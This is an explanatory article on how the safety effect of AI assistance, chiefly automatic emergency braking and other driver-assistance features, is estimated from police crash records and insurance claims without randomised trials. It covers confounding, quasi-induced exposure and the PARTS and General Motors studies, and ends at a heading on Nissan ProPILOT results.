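# Measuring the Real-World Safety Effect of AI Assistance from Observational Data

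## How a safety effect is estimated without a randomised trial

An AI assistant is software that does part or nearly all of a task while a person or company remains answerable for the result. It may keep a car in its lane, mark a suspicious patch on a scan, suggest code or draft a reply to a customer. Mistakes in such work can injure people or cost them money, so once an assistant is in wide use, regulators, insurers, hospitals and buyers want to know whether it has made harm rarer or more common.

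The standard way to estimate a safety effect is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the assistance or go without it, then count the harm in both groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the assistance.

Many AI assistants have never been tested in a randomised trial. One reason is that serious harms are rare. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, cites a calculation that 100 cars would have to drive non-stop for 12.5 years to show a fatal crash rate no worse than the American average. Products also change quickly. A carmaker can update the software in its whole fleet overnight, so by the end of a three-year trial, nobody may be driving the version it tested. *Position*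 (2026), a paper on the neglect of real treatment outcomes in medical AI, acknowledges that randomised trials of AI deployments may also be too expensive to run. It cites an estimate that only about 5% of published external evaluations of medical AI used real patient data.

People adopt AI tools without waiting for randomised trials. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that warns staff when a patient may be about to get worse. Yet *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a systematic review of such early warning scores that found only one trial randomising individual patients. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Once staff rely on a tool, it's also hard to find people willing to work without it for an experiment.

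Without a randomised trial, researchers rely on observational data, which are records of ordinary use such as insurance claims, police reports, patient files and a program's change history. Researchers can learn a good deal from these records, but each method needs an assumption that random assignment would have made unnecessary.

### Harm, exposure and the counterfactual

The quantity everyone is after is simple to write down:

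effect = harm among users with the assistance − harm the same users would have had without it

The last term, the counterfactual, is what would have happened to the same people or cases without the assistance. Nobody ever observes it. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), the standard textbook on these methods, gives the example of a patient who receives a new heart on 1 January and dies five days later. Whether the transplant killed the patient depends on what would have happened without it, which no record shows. The effect on a single person is therefore generally unknowable. Researchers can hope to estimate the average effect for a group if they find other people whose outcomes can stand in for the unobserved ones, and each method below is a way of choosing those people.

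Comparing safety requires a rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could have happened, such as miles driven, insured vehicle years, patient visits or code changes. If one maker's cars had 200 crashes last year and another's had 50, the first maker's cars may be more dangerous, or they may have covered ten times the distance.

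Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the agency has not adjusted the published counts for exposure. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, concludes that researchers cannot calculate or compare crash rates from these data. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) was still urging the regulator to require standardised reporting of miles travelled. Some researchers use crashes that the technology cannot affect as a stand-in for the missing mileage, a method called quasi-induced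 exposure.

When the miles driven are known, the most convenient stand-in for the counterfactual is an external benchmark, a rate taken from a different population, such as all drivers in a country. But such benchmarks can be misleading. Goodall notes that national crash rates are often unsuitable because they are based on different roads, older cars and different definitions of a crash. Comparing the same cars with the assistance on and off can be just as misleading, though it appears more reliable.

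### A feature that does nothing

Suppose a driver-assistance feature has no effect on safety. Cars crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles in cities, whether the feature is on or off. Drivers like to use it on highways, so 90% of assisted miles are highway miles, compared with 30% of manual miles. After ten million assisted miles and ten million manual miles, the records would contain the following:

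| | Highway miles | City miles | Highway crashes | City crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 9 million | 1 million | 9 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Manual | 3 million | 7 million | 3 | 28 | 3.1 |

The assisted rate is 13 crashes over ten million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. The manual rate is 31 crashes over the same distance, or 3.1 per million. A company could accurately report that drivers crash 58% less often per mile with the feature on, even though the feature has no effect on crashes in this example.

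The repair is called standardisation. Instead of letting each group keep its own mix of roads, the analyst works out what each group's rate would be on one common mix:

standardised rate = (highway rate × highway share) + (city rate × city share)

Of all twenty million miles, 60% were driven on highways and 40% in cities. Weighting each group's crash rates by those shares gives 1 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.2 crashes per million miles for both assisted and manual driving, so the 58% difference disappears. Another common mix would give a different figure (3.1 with the manual mix), but the two rates would still be equal. If a feature helped on highways and did nothing in cities, the choice of mix would matter, because the estimated benefit would depend on the mix's share of highway driving.

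Tesla's published figures for 2018 to early 2021 gave a crash rate that was on average 43% lower with Autopilot, its system for steering and speed control, than with only the cars' active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall found a study of instrumented cars in which 93% of Autopilot miles, but only 30% of the other miles, were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more. After adjustment for road type, the difference in crash rates shrank from 43% to 10%. Tesla had not published crash rates by road type, so Goodall used a ratio from another study, in which drivers crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it, and assumed that it held for Teslas. The 10% is therefore somewhat uncertain, but the direction of the correction is hard to dispute.

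Standardisation adjusts only for the variables the analyst splits the data by. If drivers also preferred the feature in dry weather, the 2.2 for assisted miles would be too low, and a table of road types would not show the error.

### How comparisons go wrong

Road type in this example is a confounder, a factor that influences both whether assistance is used and whether harm occurs, and so distorts the comparison. Weather can be another, because some systems don't work in heavy rain and rain also causes crashes. Confounders can also vary within a single drive. Goodall observes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier moments than cruising in a lane. Manual miles may therefore be riskier than assisted miles even when the road, car and time of day are the same.

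The distortion can also make assistance look less safe than it is. Doctors give treatment to the patients who need it most, and those patients do worse than others even when the treatment helps. This is called confounding by indication, a distortion that arises because assistance is used more, or less, in cases that are already riskier. For example, a doctor who consults an AI system only about baffling cases will have worse outcomes with it than without it.

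Hernán and Robins work through an invented example with 20 heart patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died, as did 3 of the 7 who did not, so the risk of death looks 1.26 times as high with a transplant. But 9 of the 13 transplant patients were in critical condition, compared with 3 of the 7 others. Two thirds of the critical patients and a quarter of the rest died, whether or not they received a transplant. Standardised to the mix of all 20 patients, the risk is 0.5 with or without a transplant. This is the same adjustment as in the road-mix calculation, but the bias runs in the opposite direction, making a treatment with no effect look harmful.

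Another problem is detection bias, the distortion that arises when the assistance changes how often harm is noticed or recorded. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to get in touch. The raw counts would then make the first manufacturer's cars look more dangerous. Adjusting for drivers or roads does not correct this, because the error is in the count of harms.

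When harm is too rare to count or too slow to appear, researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which is easier to count and assumed to track the harm. For instance, they may count warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws instead of actual break-ins. Even a flawless comparison can mislead if the number of warnings doesn't track the number of break-ins.

### Access and use

"The effect of the assistance" can mean the effect of access or the effect of use. Access means the assistance was available, for example because the car had the feature or the hospital had installed the software. Use means it was switched on or consulted in the case at hand.

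The effect of access is usually easier to estimate than the effect of use. A car's equipment is on record, but police crash records, as Goodall points out, do not show whether a driving system was running at the time. More fundamentally, access often depends on things that have little bearing on the risk of the moment, such as the model year or the date a hospital's contract began, whereas use depends on the driver's or doctor's judgement of the situation, which is related to risk. Access has confounders too, since people who pay extra for safety equipment may be careful people, but these confounders are more likely to have been recorded.

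What users ask about, however, is use. A driver wants to know whether to press the button.

The effect of having access to a feature can be much smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose drivers who have a feature use it on 30% of their miles, it prevents 10% of the crashes on those miles, and crashes would otherwise be spread evenly over all miles. Access then lowers total crashes by only 3%. Dividing that 3% by the 30% recovers the 10% effect of use. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate, with access as the instrument, and Hernán and Robins list access to a treatment among the commonly proposed instruments. The estimate is valid only if access changes harm solely through use, and if access and harm share no causes. No data can verify either condition. The first would fail if drivers who had grown used to the feature paid less attention when it was off.

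This dilution can hide harm. Suppose a feature doubled the crash risk on the 2% of miles where drivers used it. Total crashes would rise by only 2%, which most studies could not tell from chance, so a researcher might report that access to the feature was harmless. Hernán and Robins similarly warn that in a randomised trial, comparing the groups as assigned can make a drug look safe merely because many of the people assigned to it never took it, or stopped before it could hurt them.

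### Four ways to find a stand-in

A matched cohort compares users with non-users who share recorded characteristics, such as age band, car model and kind of neighbourhood. Exact matches become scarce with more than a few characteristics, so researchers often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics uses the assistance. They then pair a user whose score is 0.4, for example, with a non-user whose score is about 0.4. The method assumes that the records contain every confounder, correctly measured. No test can confirm this assumption, and Hernán and Robins say it will always be wrong to some extent.

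A sensitivity analysis tests how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change a study's conclusion, by repeating the analysis under several guesses about that factor. Suppose a study finds that transplants cut the risk of death to 0.6 times what it would have been, and a critic objects that smokers are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die with or without one. Adjusting for smoking might move the 0.6 to 0.7, which leaves most of the benefit. To eliminate a large effect, an unmeasured factor has to be strongly related to both the treatment and the harm.

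Matching also needs overlap between the propensity scores of users and non-users. If every doctor at one hospital uses an assistant and no doctor at another does, a score that includes the hospital will predict use perfectly and leave nobody to pair. A propensity model is meant to balance the confounders, and it can do that while predicting use rather badly, so judging it by its predictive accuracy can mislead people.

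A before-and-after comparison measures harm in the same people or institutions before and after they adopt a tool. For example, a hospital counts deaths in the year before it switched on an alert and in the year after. Stable features of the hospital, such as its location, usual patients and building quality, cannot explain a difference between the two years. The method assumes that nothing else that affects harm changed at the same time, but in a working hospital something nearly always does. New staff arrive, a flu season is mild, or a ward closes. Institutions also tend to buy safety tools after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one with or without the tool. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that most of the evidence on hospital early warning scores comes from before-and-after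 comparisons and simple associations, and describes both as vulnerable to bias.

Difference-in-differences deals with changes that hit everyone. It takes the change over time among adopters and subtracts the change over the same period among non-adopters:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose crashes fall from 12 to 9 per thousand vehicles among fleets that adopt AI assistance, and from 8 to 7 among other fleets. The adopters improved by 3, but the other fleets improved by 1 without adopting, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2 crashes per thousand vehicles. The method's main advantage is that the groups can start at different levels, but it does require parallel trends. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025), a paper on relaxing this condition, defines it to mean that, absent treatment, the outcome of the eventually treated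 group would have evolved in the same way as that of the never-treated group.

Assuming that the adopters' crashes would have fallen "in the same way" as the other fleets' can mean by the same number or by the same proportion. The other fleets' crashes fell from 8 to 7 per thousand, a drop of 1, or one eighth. If the adopters' rate would also have fallen by 1, from 12 to 11, then their actual rate of 9 implies an effect of 2. If it would have fallen by one eighth, to 10.5, the effect is 1.5. These four rates can't show which estimate is right. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a guide to the econometrics, asks researchers to justify their choice. It also recommends plotting the groups' paths over several periods to see whether they ran parallel before adoption. With few data points, a real divergence can go unnoticed, so the guide also recommends checking whether the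 test could have detected one and reporting how far the conclusion holds if the trends were not quite parallel.

The assumption is most plausible when users did not choose when to adopt the assistance. A staggered rollout, an outage or a ban can change who has the assistance for reasons outside users' control. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment.

Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off, and can be used when help depends on whether a score passes that cut-off. In *Can routine assessment of older people’s mental health lead to improved outcomes*, researchers contacted the family doctor of anyone who scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire, and compared scores six months later. Someone who scores 10 is hardly different from someone who scores 9, so near the cut-off the rule assigns help almost at random. An AI system that alerts a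 nurse whenever a patient's risk score passes a set level could be studied in the same way. The design assumes that people close to the cut-off differ in nothing important except the help, which fails if anyone can nudge a score across, or if some other intervention starts at the same score. In the depression study, 51 of the 52 people above the cut-off got the intervention, so the cut-off was "sharp". Where passing the cut-off only makes help more likely, the design is "fuzzy", and the difference between having access to help and using it matters again. Both designs estimate the effect for people near the cut-off and provide little information about the effect on the very sick or the very well.

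### Writing down the trial that nobody ran

All these designs leave the researcher many choices, and some of the worst errors come from choices nobody noticed making. Target trial emulation is a method for making these choices explicit. The researcher first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would have answered the question, then imitates each part of it using the records. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, gives a 21-item checklist for reporting such a study.

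For a steering feature that reaches some cars through a software update, the protocol has to state who is eligible (say, owners of one model with at least a year of driving on record) and which strategies it compares, such as using the feature on every highway trip versus never using it. The trial would assign drivers to these strategies at random, but a researcher working from records has to group them by what they did when the update arrived, and adjust for age, mileage, past claims and anything else that might have influenced that choice. Follow-up starts for everyone when the update arrives, which is called time zero, and lasts for a year. The outcome might be crashes with an injury. The protocol also has to state whether the researcher wants the effect of being assigned to a strategy or the effect of sticking to it, which is much the same as the distinction between access and use.

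A poorly chosen time zero, the point at which follow-up begins, can bias the estimate. Suppose an analyst defined "users" as drivers who had covered 5,000 miles with the feature on, but counted their crashes from the day of the update. Anyone who wrecked the car after 2,000 miles could never become a user, so the users' first 5,000 miles would be free of wrecks by definition. This would make the feature look safer than it is. Epidemiologists call this period immortal time, because a subject cannot die during it and still be counted. The mistake could hardly occur in a real trial, which assigns drivers to groups before follow-up begins. Writing down the trial that the study is meant to imitate makes the mistake easy to see.

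Cashin and colleagues caution that the procedure, done properly, should remove only the biases that come from using the data wrongly. Confounding, measurement errors and missing records are faults in the data themselves, so they remain. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because it implies a closer likeness to a trial than the result can have. Records can reproduce neither random assignment nor blinding (keeping people unaware of which treatment they got). The objection to the word seems fair, but it is hardly a reason to skip the procedure, and Vart agrees that the framework has helped researchers avoid design flaws.

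Drug researchers can test how close observational studies come to the truth by using observational data to imitate a randomised trial that was actually run, then comparing the results. The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this with insurance records. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) points out that the project's decisive check was the trial itself, which is unavailable where no trial exists.

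## Automatic emergency braking in police crash records

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, a radar or both to detect a vehicle ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is close. Because its function is narrow and police records show its failures as crashes in which a car ran into the one in front, researchers have estimated its effect quite precisely without knowing how far most of the cars travelled.

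The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers and NHTSA set up in 2018 to pool their data. MITRE, a not-for-profit company, holds the records and runs the analysis so that nobody can trace a result to a single manufacturer. The carmakers sell the feature and also help direct the research on its benefits.

### Linking cars to crashes

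A police report describes the road, the weather and the injuries, but it doesn't reliably show whether a car had automatic emergency braking. The model name isn't enough to tell, because for years the feature was optional on many models. But the carmaker knows what it installed in each car at the factory, and each car has a unique 17-character vehicle identification number that also appears in the police report. Researchers can use this number to match carmakers' records to police reports and identify which of the crashed cars had the feature.

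PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers, covering 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records to police reports from 16 states on 21.2 million crashes between 2016 and 2023. MITRE found 7.7 million of the vehicles in the reports, and 2.1 million of those had been in the kinds of crash the study needed.

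The linked records still don't include mileage for the equipped and unequipped cars. The two groups surely differ, since equipped cars tend to be newer and have had fewer years to crash.

### Quasi-induced exposure

PARTS uses quasi-induced exposure to make up for the missing mileage data. Emergency braking should prevent a car from striking the vehicle in front, but it should not affect how often other drivers hit that car from behind, which depends mostly on how much time the car spends in traffic. The number of times a group of cars is struck from behind can therefore serve as a rough substitute for the group's mileage. PARTS calls these cases control crashes.

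A car counts as striking only if its first point of contact was at 11, 12 or 1 o'clock, where 12 is the centre of the front bumper, and as struck only if it was at 5, 6 or 7 o'clock. The definitions exclude cars that were parked or backing up, and crashes with more than two vehicles. Aukema, Berman and colleagues explain in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the partnership's first study, that the two-vehicle rule reduces the risk of confusing which car struck the other.

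The estimate comes from an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (striking ÷ struck, among equipped cars) / (striking ÷ struck, among unequipped cars)

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio

Take some invented counts:

| | Striking crashes | Struck crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped | 300 | 600 |
| Unequipped | 800 | 800 |

Other drivers hit the equipped cars 600 times and the unequipped cars 800 times, so the equipped cars probably covered about three quarters of the distance. Without the feature, they should have had about 600 striking crashes, three quarters of the unequipped cars' 800. They had 300, a reduction of 50%. The formula gives the same result: (300 ÷ 600) / (800 ÷ 800) = 0.5. Comparing only the striking crashes, 300 against 800, would overstate the reduction at more than 60% because it ignores the difference in distance.

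This works because each count is a rate multiplied by miles driven. If equipped cars strike others at a rate of *s*₁ per mile and other drivers strike them at a rate of *k* per mile, the ratio of the two counts is *s*₁/*k*, whatever the mileage. For unequipped cars, it is *s*₀/*k*. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives *s*₁/*s*₀, the ratio of striking rates that the method is meant to estimate. The *k* cancels only if it is the same for both groups, and most serious objections to the method concern that condition.

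PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025) gives the real counts from the same data. Equipped cars had 115,248 striking crashes and 364,432 struck crashes, a ratio of 0.32. Unequipped cars had 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The odds ratio is therefore 0.42, which would mean a 58% reduction. PARTS estimates a smaller reduction, 49%, because it adjusts for other differences between the two groups.

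### Adding covariates

The adjustment uses logistic regression, a standard method for modelling an outcome with two possible values. Here the outcome is whether a car in the dataset was striking or struck:

log(odds of striking) = β₀ + β₁ × equipped + β₂ × covariate₂ + β₃ × covariate₃ + …

"Equipped" is 1 for a car with emergency braking and 0 for a car without it. The other terms, called covariates, are recorded characteristics that might also affect the odds. The odds ratio with the covariates held constant is e^β₁. For example, a β₁ of −0.675 gives an odds ratio of 0.509 and an effectiveness of 49.1%. Without covariates, the model would give the crude 58%.

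PARTS included the driver's age and sex, alcohol or drugs, distraction, seat-belt use, and whether anyone over 65 was in the car. It also included weather, road surface, light, curves, intersections, speed limit, and the state and year of the crash. For the vehicle, it included size class, model year, and whether a fleet had bought it.

Confounders bias this comparison less than an ordinary comparison of crash rates. If equipped cars spend more time in heavy traffic, and heavy traffic raises striking and struck crashes by the same proportion, the ratio of striking to struck crashes doesn't change. A confounder still biases the ratio if it changes one kind of crash more than the other. Drunk drivers, for instance, presumably hit other vehicles far more often than they are hit.

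The most worrying omission is driving style. PARTS had no data on whether drivers were aggressive or cautious, and habitual tailgaters strike other cars more often than they are struck. If cautious people were more likely to pay for emergency braking, the 49% is too high. But driving style alone could explain the 49% only if it gave unequipped drivers about twice the striking-to-struck ratio of equipped drivers of the same age and sex, in similar cars on similar roads. A difference that large seems unlikely.

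### What PARTS found

The table gives the November study's estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For emergency braking, the relevant crash is striking another vehicle from behind; for pedestrian braking, it is hitting a pedestrian or cyclist head-on; and for the lane systems, it is running off the road alone. The control crash is the same for every feature.

| Feature | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
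|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian braking | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane-departure warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

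For pedestrian braking, "all crashes" means crashes with at least a possible injury, because people seldom report the others. Police officers at the scene, not doctors, assigned the injury grades. The label "moderate or worse" overstates the severity of most rear-end crashes in that group, since nearly 90% of them involved nothing beyond a suspected minor injury. For those minor-injury crashes alone, the reduction was 57.0%.

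Emergency braking is less effective against the most serious crashes. PARTS suggests that these often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle. The study also cannot separate crashes that the braking prevented from crashes that it made milder. If braking turns a crash that would have broken someone's leg into one that only dents a bumper, the injury count falls just as it would if the crash had been prevented.

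The lane systems did much less. A warning alone had no detectable effect, and systems that steer the car back into its lane cut road departures by about 5%. The evidence for pedestrian braking is borderline. The partnership's first study, with 47 million vehicles, estimated the same 49% effect for emergency braking but detected no effect for pedestrian braking.

The effectiveness of emergency braking also varied, and was lower for older drivers, in the dark, on curves, on wet roads and in full-size pickups. In the January study, effectiveness rose by about 4% for every 1,000-pound decrease in vehicle weight. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked at the crashes that still happen and found equipped cars over-represented in rear-end striking crashes with older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. It used the same linked records, so it examines the earlier pattern more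 closely but does not independently confirm it. PARTS describes the findings as associations and wants further research into their causes.

### Do equipped cars get hit from behind more often?

An automatic system may brake later and harder than an attentive driver would, leaving the driver behind less time to react. Equipped cars would then be struck more often per mile. The analyst would mistake these extra crashes for extra miles of driving and overestimate the benefit. For example, if equipped cars were struck 10% more often per mile, PARTS's estimate of 49% would correspond to a true effect of about 44%.

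Quasi-induced exposure cannot detect this error, because it has no other measure of distance. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) therefore used actual mileage. The nine carmakers supplied odometer readings, taken at dealer visits or sent by the cars, for 8.6 million vehicles. Each company contributed data on one small SUV model and one pickup model, covering model years 2018 to 2023. MITRE estimated each vehicle's mileage at the end of every year and linked the results to 279,993 crash-involved vehicles.

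Other drivers hit equipped vehicles from behind 0.39 times per million miles, and unequipped ones 0.44 times. After adjustment for model year, state, calendar year and fleet ownership, the rate for equipped vehicles was 6% lower (confidence interval 1% to 10%). A version of the model that treated each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from 3% higher to 14% lower. There is no sign of the feared increase in these crashes. If the 6% reduction is real, quasi-induced exposure slightly underestimates the benefit of emergency braking.

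The two methods gave similar results on the same vehicles. Per mile driven, emergency braking cut striking crashes by 50% (47 to 53). Quasi-induced exposure, with the same covariates, gave a 48% reduction (44 to 51). The 6% difference roughly accounts for this gap, since dividing the rate ratio of 0.50 by 0.94 gives 0.53, or a 47% reduction.

The check covers only two classes of vehicle, and PARTS couldn't adjust for drivers' age and sex or the kind of road, because odometers don't record who drove or where. Hard braking may cause some rear impacts that the check misses because calmer drivers in the equipped vehicles avoid enough others to offset them. The check also tests only for errors in measuring exposure, not for confounding in general. If cautious people tend to choose equipped cars, for example, both methods would share the resulting error.

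This is reasonably reassuring for emergency braking, because other drivers would have to hit equipped cars about twice as often per mile for a feature with no effect to show a 49% reduction. The estimate for pedestrian braking is much more sensitive to this bias. If cars with that feature were struck just 9% more often per mile, an 8.5% benefit could be entirely an artefact, and if they were struck less often, the true benefit would be larger. The confidence intervals don't account for this bias, because they cover only random error and are calculated on the assumption that the control crash is valid.

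The control crash, being hit from behind, is least suitable for the lane systems because it happens in traffic, whereas single cars run off the road more often in rural areas with high speed limits. A car driven mostly in rural areas may have many chances to leave the road and few to be rear-ended. Mileage data could in principle resolve this problem, but for lane systems they gave a reduction of 13% with an interval from −25% to 40%, which is too wide to show whether the systems reduce crashes.

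### When almost every new car has the feature

The comparison also needs cars without emergency braking, which are becoming rare in newer model years. About half of the crash-involved vehicles from model year 2019 lacked it, but very few from later years did. GM (2026) lists it as standard equipment even on its American models priced under $30,000. Making it standard reduces the concern about self-selection, since buyers get the feature without asking for it, but leaves researchers with almost no comparison group.

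Comparing a 2022 car that has the feature with a 2017 car that lacks it would be unfair, because newer cars tend to crash less anyway. PARTS handles this by extrapolating. It takes only the unequipped cars from model years 2015 to 2019 and measures how their log odds of striking changed from one model year to the next. Emergency braking cannot explain that trend, since none of these cars had it. PARTS then assumes that the trend continued and removes it from the later estimates:

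adjusted coefficient = coefficient for equipped cars − yearly trend × (model year − 2019)

The coefficient for equipped cars compares them with unequipped cars from 2019. In an invented example, the coefficient is −0.80 for model year 2022, and the log odds among unequipped cars had been falling by 0.03 a year. Three years of that trend come to −0.09, so the adjusted coefficient is −0.71, and the estimated effect drops from 55% to 51%. Researchers made a similar adjustment for electronic stability control, an earlier safety feature, once it had become standard on most vehicles.

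Without the adjustment, the emergency braking estimates for recent cars would include the effects of every other improvement in new cars, but the adjusted estimates depend on a straight line drawn through five model years. Nobody can check whether that line holds for 2022 cars, because few of them were built without emergency braking.

This matters for the study's finding that the technology is getting better. The results section reports that the estimated reduction in all striking crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023, though the executive summary gives 44% and 53%. The estimate rose from 49.1% to 58.5% for moderate or worse injuries and from 36.1% to 44.3% for fatal or serious injuries, but neither of these increases was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

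The 45.5% estimate compares equipped cars with real unequipped cars of the same age, while the 51.6% estimate relies on extrapolation. If new cars in general improved faster after 2019 than before, some of the six-point gain came from something other than better braking systems. If they improved more slowly, the gain is understated. The January study gives some separate evidence that system quality matters, since emergency braking was less effective in models that failed to meet NHTSA's test criteria for it.

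The spread of emergency braking also affects the control crashes. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), a study by the University of Michigan and General Motors (GM), found that the odds of a GM car being the striking vehicle rather than the struck one were 1.63 times as high in 2021 as in 2012, probably because more of the cars behind it could brake automatically. A mile of driving in 2021 therefore produced fewer struck crashes than a mile in 2012. This does not bias the comparison if it lowers the struck counts of equipped and unequipped cars by the same proportion in any given year. Both research groups include the year of the crash as a covariate to separate changes over time from the effect of a feature.

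### Installed but perhaps switched off

PARTS data show which features each car had when it left the factory, but not whether a feature was on or working at the time of the crash. The estimates therefore measure the effect of access to a feature rather than its use, and drivers who switch the feature off make the estimated effect smaller.

The dilution probably matters most for the lane systems, which drivers turn off more often than emergency braking. Leslie and colleagues note that some drivers find lane-departure alerts annoying, and that a feature in use only half the time might be about twice as effective when it is on. If lane keeping were in use half the time, its 5.3% would become roughly 11%, still far below the effect of emergency braking. PARTS says a proper answer would require counting the miles driven with the feature both available and engaged.

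A regulator deciding whether to require automatic emergency braking in every new car may care more about the effect of access. That estimate includes drivers who switch the feature off and any who follow the car ahead more closely because they trust the brakes.

### Why there is no estimate for deaths

The 41.8% reduction covers fatal and serious injuries together, so it isn't an estimate of lives saved. This combined group makes up only about 1% of the striking crashes and includes 1,064 equipped vehicles. When PARTS tried to analyse fatal crashes separately, the model was unstable and the results were not statistically significant.

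More data would fix the small numbers, but PARTS cites earlier research suggesting that the assumptions behind quasi-induced exposure may fail for fatal crashes. This is plausible, since the driving that leads to fatal crashes may be quite different from the driving of people who are hit from behind at a junction. PARTS plans to use a national database of all fatal crashes and a different measure of exposure.

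### The General Motors studies

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute has been running similar studies of GM cars for longer. In the 2022 study, Leslie and colleagues matched 10.9 million vehicles to police reports from 14 states and found 635,712 that had crashed. Emergency braking cut rear-end striking crashes by 45% in cars with radar and by 40% in cars that relied on a camera alone. For crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, the reductions were 58% and 55%. A system that only warned the driver achieved a 20% reduction, which is consistent with much of the benefit coming from the braking itself.

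The estimated effect of the radar systems stayed at 45% or 46% across four successive studies, as the number of vehicles grew ninefold. Leslie and colleagues compare their results with an IIHS estimate of 43% for early GM cars. That estimate used insured vehicle years as its measure of exposure, so it did not depend on control crashes.

The latest study in the series, which UMTRI (2026) summarises, covers about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 and more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. It found 57% fewer rear-end striking crashes with injuries, close to PARTS's 55.3%. Lane keeping cut road departures with injuries by 14%, somewhat more than PARTS found.

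Estimates for pedestrian braking differ widely, with a 35% reduction in injury crashes in GM's cars against 8.5% in PARTS. The Michigan estimates have also risen, from 13% and 14% in earlier studies, neither statistically significant, to 23% in 2022. GM's recent systems may be better than the average of nine carmakers' systems since 2015. But pedestrian crashes are rare (the 2022 study had only 1,298), and modest effects are sensitive to the choice of comparison cars and covariates. Quoting either figure as the general effect of pedestrian braking would be unwise.

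The studies that agree closely on emergency braking are not fully independent. GM sponsored the 2022 study, employed three of its five authors, and supplies data to PARTS. PARTS modelled its method on Michigan's and takes advice from Michigan researchers. An error in the shared method would probably appear in both sets of results, so the mileage check and the IIHS estimate are more valuable than another study that uses control crashes.

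All these percentages refer to the one type of crash the feature is meant to prevent. Leslie and colleagues point out that rear-end crashes are about 31% of all American crashes, so even if every car had a system that prevented 45% of them, total crashes would fall by about 14%. For the same reason, insurance claims that mix many types of crash should show a much smaller benefit.

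## Insurance claims for BMW, Nissan and Mazda cars with driver assistance

Insurers pay for many minor crashes that are never reported to the police, so their claims provide a second way to evaluate the same features. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a non-profit sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, according to IIHS (2024). HLDI has used these claims to study both emergency braking and partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously while the driver watches the road.

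### From claims to an effect

HLDI measures exposure in insured vehicle years. One car insured for a year counts as one vehicle year, and so do two cars insured for six months each. Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by exposure.

American car insurance consists of several coverages, and HLDI analyses each separately. Collision coverage pays for damage to the at-fault driver's own car. Property damage liability pays for damage the driver causes to other people's vehicles and property, and bodily injury liability pays for injuries the driver causes to others. Two other coverages pay for injuries to people in the insured car.

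The claims data don't include the type of crash, but the type of coverage gives a rough indication of it. A driver who runs into the car in front damages someone else's property, so emergency braking should mainly reduce property damage liability claims. A driver who hits a pole may file only a collision claim, and a system that brakes for vehicles ahead would not have prevented that crash.

As in the PARTS studies, the carmaker supplies the identification numbers of the cars that have each feature. HLDI then fits a similar regression of claim frequency, which compares cars of the same model and model year with and without the feature. The other covariates include the calendar year, the state, the number of registered vehicles per square mile, and the driver's age, sex and marital status. In HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019), for example, cars with emergency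 braking had 2% fewer collision claims than comparable cars without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### The early ProPILOT result

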